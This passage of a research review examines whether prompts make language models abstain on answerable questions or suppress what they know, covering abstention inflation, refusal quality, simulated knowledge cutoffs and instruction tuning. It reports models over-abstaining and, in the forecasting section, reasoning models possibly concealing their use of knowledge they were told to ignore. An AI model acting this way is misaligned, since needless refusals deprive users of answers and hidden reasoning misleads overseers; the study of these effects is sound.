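In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that prompts create abstention. They asked three models whether a statement was true or false given a set of facts, then asked again with "Unknown" as a third choice. Every statement was either true or false, so "Unknown" was never correct. Half of the 1,000 problems came from FLD, a computer-generated set with facts such as "Kendra is presidential if that greenbottle is a thirstiness", and half came from FOLIO, which people wrote.

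| Model | Problems | Correct without "Unknown" | Correct with it | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

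Accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Ling and colleagues call this effect "Abstention Inflation" and argue that models have learned to imitate the look of abstention. A partner company hosted the models on its own machines, and Ling and colleagues report that they performed very differently from the public versions, so these results are a poor guide to how the public versions behave.

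Wrong answers also fell, from about 21% to 6%. The option to abstain removed about 15 wrong answers for every 20 right ones, so it raises the score when *k* is above about 1.35.

The "Unknown" option lowered accuracy much less on four-choice quizzes. On MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects, no model lost more than 0.6 points. The largest loss on medical exam questions was 2.9 points, and the average over four quizzes was 1.2. These results are more relevant to memory because the logic problems supply every fact the model needs. When questions required recall, a bare "Unknown" option suppressed almost nothing. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' multiple-choice test, models almost never chose "Insufficient information" when the context stated the answer and no instruction restricted them.

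A difference in wording may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of question. The quiz prompt only gained a fifth option, but the FLD prompt's instruction also changed, so that models had to decide whether the statement was "true, false, or undetermined" rather than true or false. When Ling and colleagues relabeled the three choices as A, B and C, the models abstained about as often as before, but that version kept the new instruction, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of its wording.

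The instruction also affects their most striking result. When they replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often, within 6.2 points in every case. One response included the line "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." They conclude that the extra option triggers abstention whatever it is called. But in the prompt they still asked whether the statement was true, false or undetermined, and the random word was the only label left for "undetermined". The models seem to have inferred what the label meant. A test of whether a meaningless option is enough would need an instruction that mentions only true and false.

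In these problems, "Unknown" means that the facts neither prove nor disprove the statement. A model that looks for a proof and misses it therefore has a reason to choose "Unknown", and that choice is a logical mistake rather than a refusal to share an answer. When asked to explain their abstentions, the models cited the problem's lack of information rather than their own inability at least 94.6% of the time. Ling and colleagues take this as a failure of self-knowledge, since the models could often answer once "Unknown" was no longer an option. But a model that had simply missed the proof would give the same explanation. On 600 other problems for which "Unknown" was the right answer, the models chose it 85.1% of the time, so they weren't choosing it blindly.

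### How many abstentions hid a correct answer

To test whether the models could have answered the problems they marked "Unknown", Ling and colleagues made them choose true or false on those problems. The models were right about 66% of the time, whereas guessing would give 50%. If a model can solve a share *α* of these problems and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is *α* + (1 − *α*)/2, which equals 0.66 when *α* is about 0.32. On this estimate, the models could have solved roughly one in three of the problems on which they abstained.

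The share ranges from 5% to 67% across the six combinations of model and problem set. The lowest is for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where the model got 52.5% of its forced answers right, a result that chance could easily produce. Ling and colleagues consider this combination the clearest case against genuine uncertainty, because the model chose "Unknown" more often than it had answered correctly before. But the forced answers suggest that it had mostly been guessing. This combination also accounted for about a third of all abstentions in the experiment.

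They describe 32% as a strict lower bound, but the models had help in the rerun. It included their earlier reasoning, an instruction to "pay more attention and avoid mistakes", and an assurance that the problem could be solved. Removing "Unknown" is also a hint, because a model that finds no proof of a statement can then infer that the statement is false.

The original answers provide a check without this help. The models abstained on 34.5% of the problems and lost 19.8 points of accuracy. If the option to abstain did not change their other answers, they had originally been right on 19.8/34.5, or about 57%, of the problems on which they later abstained. The same correction for guessing implies that they knew the answers to about 15% of those problems. The ratio of lost accuracy to abstentions is between 55% and 60% for all six combinations, so the result does not depend on a single model.

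The evidence from the models' written reasoning is inconclusive. Ling and colleagues used a small language model, trained to judge whether one text supports another, to read a conclusion from each piece of reasoning. The small model failed to find the correct conclusion in 34.4% of all problems without the "Unknown" option and 37.0% with it. This change is much smaller than the drop in accuracy. They infer that the option leaves the reasoning intact and that something overrides it when the models write their final answers.

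That inference needs evidence from the problems on which the models abstained. On those problems, the reasoning pointed to the correct answer in 40.6% of cases, to the opposite answer in 37.4% and to neither in 22.1%. When it pointed to either answer, it was right 52% of the time, which is about chance. The paper acknowledges this in its appendix and bases the claim on the forced answers instead.

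One of the paper's examples shows how the reasoning can be misread. The premises imply that a man called Jack is human, and that he is either a human or a phone. The model must judge the statement that Jack is a thing and an iPhone, which is false if he can't be both human and phone. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that nothing forces Jack to be an iPhone and answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues count this as reasoning that reached "False" before the model abstained. But the model had shown only that the premises don't prove the statement and never concluded that they contradict it, so its answer followed from its reasoning.

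### Probes of the layers, and the effects of training and size

Ling and colleagues also examined the internal processing of three versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model: the base model, one trained on examples of instructions and good responses, and one trained without those examples through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into a choice of word. The logit lens applies that conversion to every layer's output to show which word would rank highest if processing stopped there.

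The prompt asked for one word, "PROVED" or "DISPROVED", and a variant added "UNKNOWN". At each of 33 layers, the researchers calculated

log *P*(UNKNOWN) − log [*P*(PROVED) + *P*(DISPROVED)],

which is the logarithm of the odds of "UNKNOWN" against the other two words. Adding the option raised this by 11.7 at the last layer in the instruction-tuned version, by 5.4 in the base model and by 0.6 in the version with only reinforcement learning. With natural logarithms, a rise of 11.7 multiplies the odds by about 120,000. Most of the increase came in the last eight layers.

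The measurement shows where in the model the odds of writing "UNKNOWN" change, and it suggests that instruction tuning strengthens that response. It is weaker evidence that the late layers override a correct answer. The variant prompt names the word and tells the model when to choose it, so the odds should rise sharply even in a model that abstains only when it should. At the last layer, the odds barely differed between abstentions and problems that the model got wrong without the option, with a gap of 1.0 in the instruction-tuned version. And because the formula adds "PROVED" and "DISPROVED" together, it can't show whether the middle layers favored the correct one. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred this part of the claim indirectly.

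They also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 at four sizes. In the two smallest, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and the rate of false abstention, which is abstaining on problems that have an answer. On FLD, each point of accuracy gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 points more false abstention. At 26 and 31 billion parameters, tuning still improved accuracy, but the gap in abstention nearly closed because tuned models abstained less as they grew and base models abstained more. Models also abstained more on problems that needed longer proofs.

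### Forced answers in a retrieval system

Forcing answers gave a very different result in a system that searches for documents. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, trained two models to search Wikipedia and then either answer or reply "unknown". The training rewarded "unknown" whenever the documents lacked the answer. They later reran the questions on which a model had abstained, using a prompt without the "unknown" instruction.

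Averaged over seven question sets, Qwen3 8B gave the correct answer to 10.94% of the questions it had abstained on and 53.84% of those it had chosen to answer. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 12.89% and 47.72%. Abstaining was therefore a good sign that the model would otherwise have been wrong.

The three studies can be compared on one scale with the formula *k* = *m*/(1 − *m*), where *m* is the share of abstentions that would otherwise have been correct answers.

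| Abstentions | Correct when the model answered | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Setiawan, supportive context, exact matches | 46% | 0.84 |
| Ling and colleagues, original answers (estimated) | 57% | 1.35 |
| Ling and colleagues, forced answers | 66% | 1.9 |
| Park and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 0.15 |
| Park and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 11% | 0.12 |

Much of the spread comes from the type of question. A guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time, while a guess at a name or a date is almost always wrong. A system that answers open questions can therefore benefit more from abstaining than the logic problems suggest.

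The low figures also come from models that Park and colleagues had trained to recognize insufficient documents, so they don't show how well a prompt alone would pick out questions to decline. The forced-answer prompt removed the option to abstain, but it still told the model to reason from the documents provided and didn't explicitly permit it to use memory. The model may have been able to answer some of the abstained questions closed-book. A test for suppressed knowledge would force an answer with a prompt that explicitly allows the model to use memory.

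### Measuring the quality of refusals

A model can abstain more often without getting better at choosing when to abstain. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately with a two-pass test. In the first pass, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, it gets only the questions it refused and is told to answer every one. The questions are then sorted into four groups, according to whether the model refused and whether its answer was wrong.

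From these counts, they estimate a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's tendency to refuse a question and its tendency to get it wrong. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means its refusals are unrelated to its errors. The data show only whether the model refused each question and whether it got it wrong, so they assume that each outcome depends on a hidden score and that the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ*. They set one cutoff to match the refusal rate and another to match the error rate, find the *ρ* that best reproduces the four counts, and convert it to the index with (6/π) arcsin(*ρ*/2).

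Suppose a model refuses 500 of 1,000 questions and would get 500 wrong if it had to answer them all. If 250 of the wrong answers fall among the refused questions, the refusals are no better than chance, and the index is 0. If 350 do, *ρ* is about 0.59 and the index is 0.57. If all 500 do, the index is 1.

Pan and colleagues ran the first pass with four increasingly cautious prompts on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 hard factual questions. The most cautious prompt told the model to prefer saying it didn't know over "risking a wrong answer". Averaged over five models, the refusal rate differed between the most and least cautious prompts by 98% of its mean, and the share of questions answered correctly fell by 80% of its mean. The index changed by an average of only 7% of its mean, although it rose by 42% for Gemma 3 12B.

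For most of these models, a more cautious prompt shifted the cutoff for refusing but barely changed how well they ranked the questions. That ranking was mediocre for most of the 16 models in the wider study, which had an index between 0.25 and 0.52 on SimpleQA. As a result, they refused many questions they could have answered and answered many others incorrectly. Making such a model more cautious removes correct answers along with errors.

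The prompts differed in their worked examples as well as in their stated attitude to risk. Each included ten examples, and the number that ended in a refusal rose from none in the least cautious prompt to six in the most cautious. One example asks when Baleka Mbete became deputy president of South Africa. The forced-answer prompt gives the answer as 2008, while the most cautious prompt marks the question "UNANSWERED". The model may have produced some of the extra refusals by imitating the examples, which would help explain why it wasn't more selective about which questions it refused.

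Refusals were less accurate when documents failed to supply the answer. The average index for five models was 0.48 on Wikipedia questions with no context, but 0.32 when the tests included passages without the answer and 0.24 when they included passages that contradicted one another. The comparison is rough because the questions with faulty passages had no correct answer to score, so Pan and colleagues had to mix them in equal numbers with the Wikipedia questions. If the pattern holds in working systems, models are worst at deciding whether to abstain when the documents don't supply the answer, which is when a strict prompt depends most on that decision.

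### Ambiguous questions and questions about dates

A model invited to abstain may still answer questions it should decline. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions about indoor video of the kind a household robot might see. They paired 1,636 answerable questions with 1,636 that a robot should decline, and measured recall, the share of the second group that a model declined. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 42.79%, compared with 91.17% for people. Changing the prompt, using larger models and adding step-by-step reasoning brought only marginal gains.

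Gemini's abstention rate varied sharply with the kind of question. It abstained on 86.3% of questions whose answer wasn't in the video, such as one about the area of a bedroom, but on 4.4% of those with an ambiguous reference, such as one about "the white cabinet" in a room with several. Abstention instructions in retrieval prompts are usually about whether the context contains enough information, a problem similar to the one Gemini already noticed. Such an instruction may help little when a question has two possible meanings, because the model can find a passage that answers one of them.

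Questions about dates raise a similar difficulty, because a fact may be true in one year and false in the next. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trade-off between accuracy and abstention on TimeQA, a set of such questions that includes some with no answer. The researchers tried to manage this trade-off with reinforcement learning. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the model gets 1 point for a justified "No Answer", up to 2 points for a correct answer, and nothing for a wrong answer or a needless abstention. If we ignore partial credit, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when the chance that the question has no answer is more than twice the chance that the model's answer is right. This training raised the rate of correct abstention by 20% over training on examples alone, but the model still showed signs of overconfidence. The rewards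 may contribute to it, since a wrong answer scores no lower than a needless abstention.

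## Experiments with instructions unrelated to retrieved documents

A strict prompt requires a model to set aside what it knows and to follow extra rules about its answer. Researchers have tested each requirement without retrieval, which helps show whether accuracy falls only with grounding instructions.

### Answering as if from an earlier year

A model's forecasts of past events are weak evidence of its forecasting ability if its training data included the outcomes. One easy remedy is to tell the model that its knowledge ends at an earlier date than it really does. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this on GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The prompt sets a date on which the model's memory ends and instructs it to assume that it never learned anything later. The success rates below are averages over the three models and two versions of the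 prompt.

| Set | Questions | Example, with cutoff | Answer under the cutoff | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 675 | Who is the US president? (2022) | Joe Biden, not Donald Trump | 82.5% |
| Semantic | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean? (about 2010) | A clock's ticking, not the video platform | 70.0% |
| Counterfactual | 689 | In what year are the Tokyo Olympics? (2018) | 2020, not 2021 | 19.2% |

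The last example does not mention the pandemic that delayed the Games, so the model has to infer that the date it learned depends on an event it is supposed to disregard. Gao and colleagues conclude that the prompt works when a question asks directly for the later fact but largely fails when that fact only affects the answer causally.

The rates are not directly comparable. In the semantic set, any shift in the model's definition towards the older meaning counted as a success. A prompt that changed the wording at random might succeed about half the time, so the 70% success rate is less impressive than it looks.

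The counterfactual set also requires more than suppression, because the model often has to work out what would have happened otherwise. Models trained to reason before answering did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, compared with 13% to 15% for DeepSeek V3. Ordinary models therefore probably failed some of the questions because of errors in reasoning.

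In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) reused one of the prompts but kept only the factual and counterfactual questions that all their models could answer without a cutoff. GPT-4o avoided the later answer on 56.7% of counterfactual questions, compared with 14.4% in the original test. Differences in question selection and scoring may explain part of the gap, but it is so large that the 19.2% average is a poor guide to how often these prompts fail.

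Asai and colleagues then had GPT-4o write two short sentences before answering, one stating its cutoff and one listing relevant events with their dates. This raised its rate to 74.0%, while asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 28.6%. They suspect that open-ended reasoning brings up the forbidden facts. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 may avoid this because they learned to reason in training, whereas GPT-4o was only told to in its prompt.

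Llama 3.3 70B often failed to follow the instruction even when asked direct questions. Asai and colleagues collected 900 historical events that the model could date correctly, set the cutoff at or before each event, and asked whether the event had ever occurred. The model gave the required "No" 72.0% of the time with the basic prompt and 89.5% with the two added sentences. Because each question names the event, the model may have inferred some of its wrong answers from the name.

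A correct answer on the benchmark doesn't show that the model has forgotten anything. One question, for a model whose memory supposedly ended in 2020, was whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender. In one reply, the model wrote that the legislature had passed the law on June 9, 2021, then wrote that it had no information about events after 2020, and answered "No", which is correct by the benchmark's standard. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that their method "cannot guarantee true forgetting".

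### Facts that shape an answer without appearing in it

Forecasts can reveal knowledge that a model doesn't state. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. 201 of the questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and 276 resolved after the latest. The researchers prompted the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If the models had complied fully, they should have forecast both groups about equally well.

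The measure was the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The instruction reduced the score gap between the two groups of questions by 48%. The remaining gap averaged 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for reasoning models. Human forecasters' scores on the two groups differed by only 0.011, so a difference in difficulty explains little of the remaining gap.

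A comparison of two models supports the same explanation. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek V3.2, whose training data covers that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ends in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers could not have been in either model's training data, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

About 98% of the models' written explanations didn't mention anything after the cutoff, yet the gap remained. Reasoning models made the fewest such mentions but had the largest gaps. This seems to conflict with their success on the counterfactual questions, but those were multiple-choice and could register only a change of option, while a forecast can shift by a few percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning taught these models to argue for outcomes they already knew without appearing to use that knowledge, but they didn't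 test this, and only three of their models were reasoning models.

The effect also appears in newer models. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models play survey respondents who know little about a subject. They paired each real item with an invented one of similar form, such as "psyllium husk" and "psyllyer humb". When the prompt said that the respondent had never heard of a real item, neither of the two models they questioned claimed to know it in any of its 96 replies. But in a separate test with the same statement in the prompt, five models rated real items with good reputations 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts on a seven-point scale.

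That effect is small, given that respondents described as experts, who were free to use what the model knew, rated well-regarded items at least 2.8 points above badly regarded ones. Real names may also sound better than invented ones, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate this from knowledge of the item. Household chemicals with documented hazards scored 0.57 points below their twins on safety. Familiarity alone is unlikely to explain that difference, though a dangerous-sounding name might.

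These experiments suggest that an instruction can keep a fact out of a reply without removing the fact's influence on the answer. The forecasting study is the strongest evidence because it controls for difficulty and compares models with different training dates. None of the experiments used retrieved documents, but a strict prompt may have the same limits. Even if a model never states what it remembers, those memories could still affect which passages it relies on.

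Models have similar trouble ignoring facts in the prompt. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had 11 open models play characters in scenes that included speech the characters couldn't hear. The models used that speech 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, although most could correctly identify what the character perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely did this. Limiting the prompt to what the character observed fixed the problem, but a designer can't remove parametric knowledge by editing the prompt.

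### Constraints that a correct answer already meets

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested whether extra instructions can do harm even when they forbid nothing the model needs. For each problem that a model had solved, they extracted five constraints from the model's correct answer, covering length, keywords, style, method and structure. They added these constraints to the problem and ran the model again. Their measure, SustainScore, is the percentage of these problems that the model solves again.

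The table shows four of the 21 models. "Multi-hop" questions require the model to combine several facts.

| Model | Mathematics | Multi-hop questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.2 | 69.8 | 55.6 |

These scores overstate the loss of accuracy, because they count successes that became failures but not failures that would have become successes. Any change of wording will change some borderline answers in each direction. Qi and colleagues tested for this by lengthening the mathematics problems without adding constraints. On average, six models lost 5.4% of their successes with the longer wording and 10.6% with the constraints. The loss from longer wording is about half the loss with constraints, though the researchers call it negligible. They report no such control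 for multi-hop questions, where borderline answers may be more common.

Some failures also came from the form of the answer. One coding constraint required the word "close" in a function or variable name. Gemini 2.5 Flash added it to the function name that the task had specified, so the code failed the test although its logic was sound. This resembles the scoring problem in Canedo's study, where the answer format affected the result. Other failures were errors in solving the problem. When the constraints included a minimum of 18 sentences, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly worked out that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but added them up to 86 instead of 122.

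To find an explanation, Qi and colleagues examined the models' attention, the weight a model gives each earlier part of the text as it writes the next word. On mathematics problems, the models paid more attention to the constraints when they failed than when they succeeded, and the difference grew towards the end of the answer. This fits the idea that constraints distract the model, but a model that has already gone wrong may also attend to the text differently. To test whether distraction causes the errors, researchers would have to reduce the attention on the constraints and see whether accuracy recovered.

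Mathematics and code mainly test reasoning, so those losses are weak evidence about parametric knowledge. The multi-hop questions are more relevant if the models had to recall the facts, but the paper doesn't specify whether the prompt supplied passages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 45.1% of the questions correctly without constraints, which suggests that the prompt may not have supplied any. Even without passages, a failure could come from either recall or reasoning.

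### Formatting rules combined with recall or arithmetic

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) provides a cleaner separation by combining the same kinds of formatting rules with different tasks. The rules included writing only in capitals, avoiding commas and ending with a set phrase. The table shows accuracy first without a rule, then with one. GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems.

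| Task | Mainly tests | o4-mini | DeepSeek V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Recall | 88.8% → 88.9% | 92.2% → 91.5% | 91.1% → 90.7% |
| MMLU | Recall and reasoning | 82.2% → 76.5% | 77.8% → 68.4% | 81.1% → 71.3% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.3% → 85.9% | 87.8% → 84.4% | 94.4% → 83.3% |

Mittal also found the reverse effect, that adding an arithmetic problem to a writing task with a formatting rule made the models follow the rule less often. Compliance fell by 2.5 points for o4-mini, 10.7 for DeepSeek and 7.0 for Llama. Stating the rule separately and repeating a reminder at the end brought compliance to 90% or more, and the accuracy figures in the table come from prompts written this way.

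In Mittal's most striking result, o4-mini's arithmetic accuracy fell from 93% on one problem without a rule to 27% on three problems with a rule. Because the number of problems also changed, the fall can't be attributed to the rule alone. Accuracy was higher, at 53.7%, with five problems and a rule, which is hard to explain if heavier demands caused the fall. The scoring program took the last number in each reply as the answer, and a limit on reply length may have cut some replies short.

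Scoring may also account for part of the MMLU loss. If the scoring program found no answer by other means, it could take the first capital letter from A to D as the answer. This could misread replies under two of the 15 rules, which required text entirely in capitals or entirely in lowercase. The TriviaQA program ignored case and accepted the right answer anywhere in the reply.

TriviaQA is the only one of these tasks that depends almost entirely on recall, and the rule lowered accuracy on it by less than one point. Interference from extra instructions therefore probably does not explain the large losses when a strict prompt comes with unhelpful documents. It could more easily explain the smaller losses when the documents contain the answer, because the model then has to read and reason while meeting several conditions at once.

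Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, argue that extra instructions do harm recall. Telling a model to act as an expert lowered its MMLU score from 71.6% to 68.0% with a minimal description of the expert and to 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the description activates instruction-following at the expense of factual recall, but they didn't test this explanation. MMLU also requires reasoning, so the lower scores may not be due only to worse recall. Mittal's TriviaQA result is evidence against a general effect on recall, although Mittal tested formatting rules, not personas.

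Studies disagree about whether asking a model to answer in JSON, a structured data format, lowers its accuracy. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that such requests cause most of the accuracy loss in open models, and that most recent closed models lose little or nothing. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that asking three open models for JSON had little effect on their arithmetic accuracy or improved it. The larger losses, from 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B to 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, came from software that blocked any output that wasn't valid JSON. The arithmetic test measures reasoning, so it can't show whether a format request affects recall.

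Restricting what an answer can contain can distort recall more directly. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026), models had to list only journal articles in computer science, a field that publishes mostly at conferences. Models without a reasoning step tended to break the rule but keep their facts accurate. Reasoning models broke it less often, but in 11% to 13% of cases they altered facts they knew, for example by presenting a real conference paper as a journal article. They also invented 11% to 12% of their references outright, compared with 6% to 9% for the other models.

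## Comparisons of models before and after training to follow instructions

An instruction can suppress an answer only if the model follows the instruction. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, follows instructions poorly. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it on examples of instructions with good replies, and usually also on people's preferences between replies. If models lose correct answers because they follow instructions, a base model should lose fewer than its tuned version when both are given a strict prompt.

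### Base models that ignore the restriction

*A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of four small models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B. Each question came from Natural Questions or TriviaQA and was accompanied by one to ten Wikipedia passages. The prompt told the model to extract the answer from the passages, or to reply "NO-RES" if none of them contained it. The base versions scored about 20% higher on average, in relative terms.

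Part of that lead came from ignoring the prompt. With one passage per question, the retrieved passage contained the answer to 39.2% of the TriviaQA questions, so a model that took every answer from the passage could not have scored above 39.2%. The base version of Llama 2 scored 55.9%, so at least about 30% of its correct answers must have come from memory.

Cuconasu and colleagues call this "recall from parametric memory" and measure it as the share of questions a model answers correctly when the documents don't contain the answer. Llama 2's base version had a higher rate than its instruction-tuned version. When they removed the NO-RES sentence but kept the command to extract the answer from the documents, the rate rose for both versions.

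The table shows accuracy on TriviaQA with and without a passage. The "template" is the set of markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply in a chat. Most tuned models are trained on text that includes these markers.

| Model | Closed-book | One passage, NO-RES rule | One passage, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 55.6% | 55.9% | 58.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned, no template | 37.3% | 32.6% | 47.3% |
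| Llama 2 7B, tuned, template | 41.7% | 23.4% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 57.4% | 44.6% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned, template | 54.9% | 16.5% | 26.9% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 60.7% | 58.7% | 59.5% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned, template | 49.3% | 45.9% | 48.2% |

Removing the sentence that gave the models a ready-made phrase for declining to answer raised the scores of the tuned Llama models by 10 to 15 points, but those of the base versions by only 2 and 5 points. Tuning had apparently taught the Llama models to act on that sentence. The command to use the documents stayed in place, so the result also suggests that such a phrase can suppress answers by itself, as it did in Moon's tests.

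Following the prompt's instructions explains only part of the gap between tuned and base models. Tuned Llama 2 also scored 14 to 18 points below its base version closed-book, when there were no documents to follow. Llama 3 is more informative because its tuned version nearly matched the base version closed-book. With one passage in the prompt, the tuned version's accuracy fell from 54.9% to 16.5%, and removing the NO-RES rule restored only 10 of the 38 lost points. The instruction to extract an answer may account for the rest, but distracting passages or the form of the replies may also contribute.

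The form mattered on Natural Questions, where Cuconasu and colleagues cut replies off after 15 tokens (words or pieces of words). With the template, tuned models often began with a phrase such as "Based on the provided documents, the answer is", which uses up most of that limit. With five passages, tuned Llama 2 scored 0.5% with the template and 19.2% without it. The limit can't be the only cause of the gap, because when a second prompt allowed 200 tokens and asked for a supporting quotation, the scores were still 8.5% with the template and 32.2% without it.

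The template may also make models worse at reading. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that tuned models lose some of their ability to extract and understand information from the user's text when the template is present. An earlier version of the paper (2024) reports that few examples in three tuning datasets depend on supplied text, and suggests that models therefore learn to give the user's words less weight. Marking the examples that do depend on supplied text improved the models' performance on reading tasks.

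The tuned models in the 2024 comparison didn't follow instructions especially well, either. Tuned Llama 2 replied "NO-RES" to only 30% of the questions whose single passage lacked the answer, while Llama 3.1 8B abstained every time in Fasolino's test. Fasolino's passages were off-topic, which is easier to notice than a search result that is related to the question but doesn't answer it. Newer models may also follow such instructions more reliably, in which case a strict prompt will suppress more of what they know.

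### Tuned models and false documents

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that instruction tuning can also make models rely less on documents. They tuned Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B on public instruction datasets and tested them every 50 training steps with documents that contradict well-known facts. In one document, an earthquake in 2030 leads Afghanistan to move its capital from Kabul to Herat, and the model is asked for the capital. They measured context reliance as the share of questions for which the model gives the document's answer.

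During tuning on a dataset called TULU, Llama 2's context reliance rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%, while its scores on standard tests kept rising. Its context reliance also fell when the test prompt told the model to answer from "the input context only".

To find the cause, Goyal and colleagues removed different sets of examples from Alpaca, another tuning dataset. The fall on questions about capitals still occurred when they removed the examples that named countries or capitals, so the model had not simply memorized those facts during tuning. It also occurred when they kept only the examples that came with a context. But it almost disappeared when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the context.

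Of the four cases, the removed examples are mostly Known-Gold, where the model could also have answered from memory. Early in tuning, the largest errors come from Unknown-Gold examples, whose answers the model can get only from the context. These errors cause most of the changes to the weights, so the model learns to use the context. Once it does this well, most of the remaining errors are on Known-Gold examples, and the model can reduce those by relying on memory.

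Goyal and colleagues prove that this can happen in a much simpler model with a single attention layer. Its input is a context *c*, a subject *s* and a relation *r*, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital", and it scores the possible answers with

*z* = *σ*<sub>c</sub>*v*(*c*) + *σ*<sub>s</sub>*v*(*s*) + *σ*<sub>r</sub>*v*(*r*).

Each *v* lists how strongly one part of the input supports each answer, and each *σ* is the attention on that part, with all the attention adding up to 1. For an unfamiliar fact, only *v*(*c*) supports the right answer, so training raises *σ*<sub>c</sub>. For a familiar fact, *v*(*s*) supports the right answer more strongly than *v*(*c*) does, so training raises *σ*<sub>s</sub>. With a suitable step size, the first training step moves attention towards the context and the second moves it back towards the subject. If the context states a false answer, the model's preference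 for that answer over the remembered one therefore rises and then falls during training.

The proof covers two steps of a model far simpler than Llama 2, so the filtering experiments are the better evidence that the same thing happens in practice.

These results are compatible with the earlier comparison because the studies used different documents and prompts. Cuconasu and colleagues measured recall from memory on questions whose passages lacked the answer, and their prompt allowed the model to decline. Goyal and colleagues used documents that stated a false answer, with prompts that didn't give the model that option. A tuned model can follow an instruction to abstain when a passage lacks the answer and still reject a passage that says Johannes Kepler wrote the *Iliad*.

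The studies also use different baselines. Goyal and colleagues measured the fall in reliance on documents from a peak partway through tuning. Llama 2 ended slightly above its starting point, so their result doesn't show that the finished model relied on documents less than the base model did. *Rewired or Gated* (2026) compares base and finished models directly in three model families. The tuned versions were much more likely to reject a false statement in the prompt and answer from memory, but only when the statement was short and unsupported.

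The mix of training examples probably affects the outcome a great deal. Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models tuned on examples with supplied text rely more on such text, and store and use less knowledge of their own. Goyal and colleagues added examples with false contexts to the Alpaca training data. The resulting model followed false biographies more often, but it was no better at following instructions to change the ending of a famous quotation. Its accuracy on SQuAD, an ordinary reading test, fell from 76% to 62%.

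Goyal and colleagues tuned only small models, and current commercial models may behave differently under a strict prompt. In Jeripity Venkata's test, all five models gave the document's false answer almost every time when told to use only the document.

### Retrieval and abstention across 27 models

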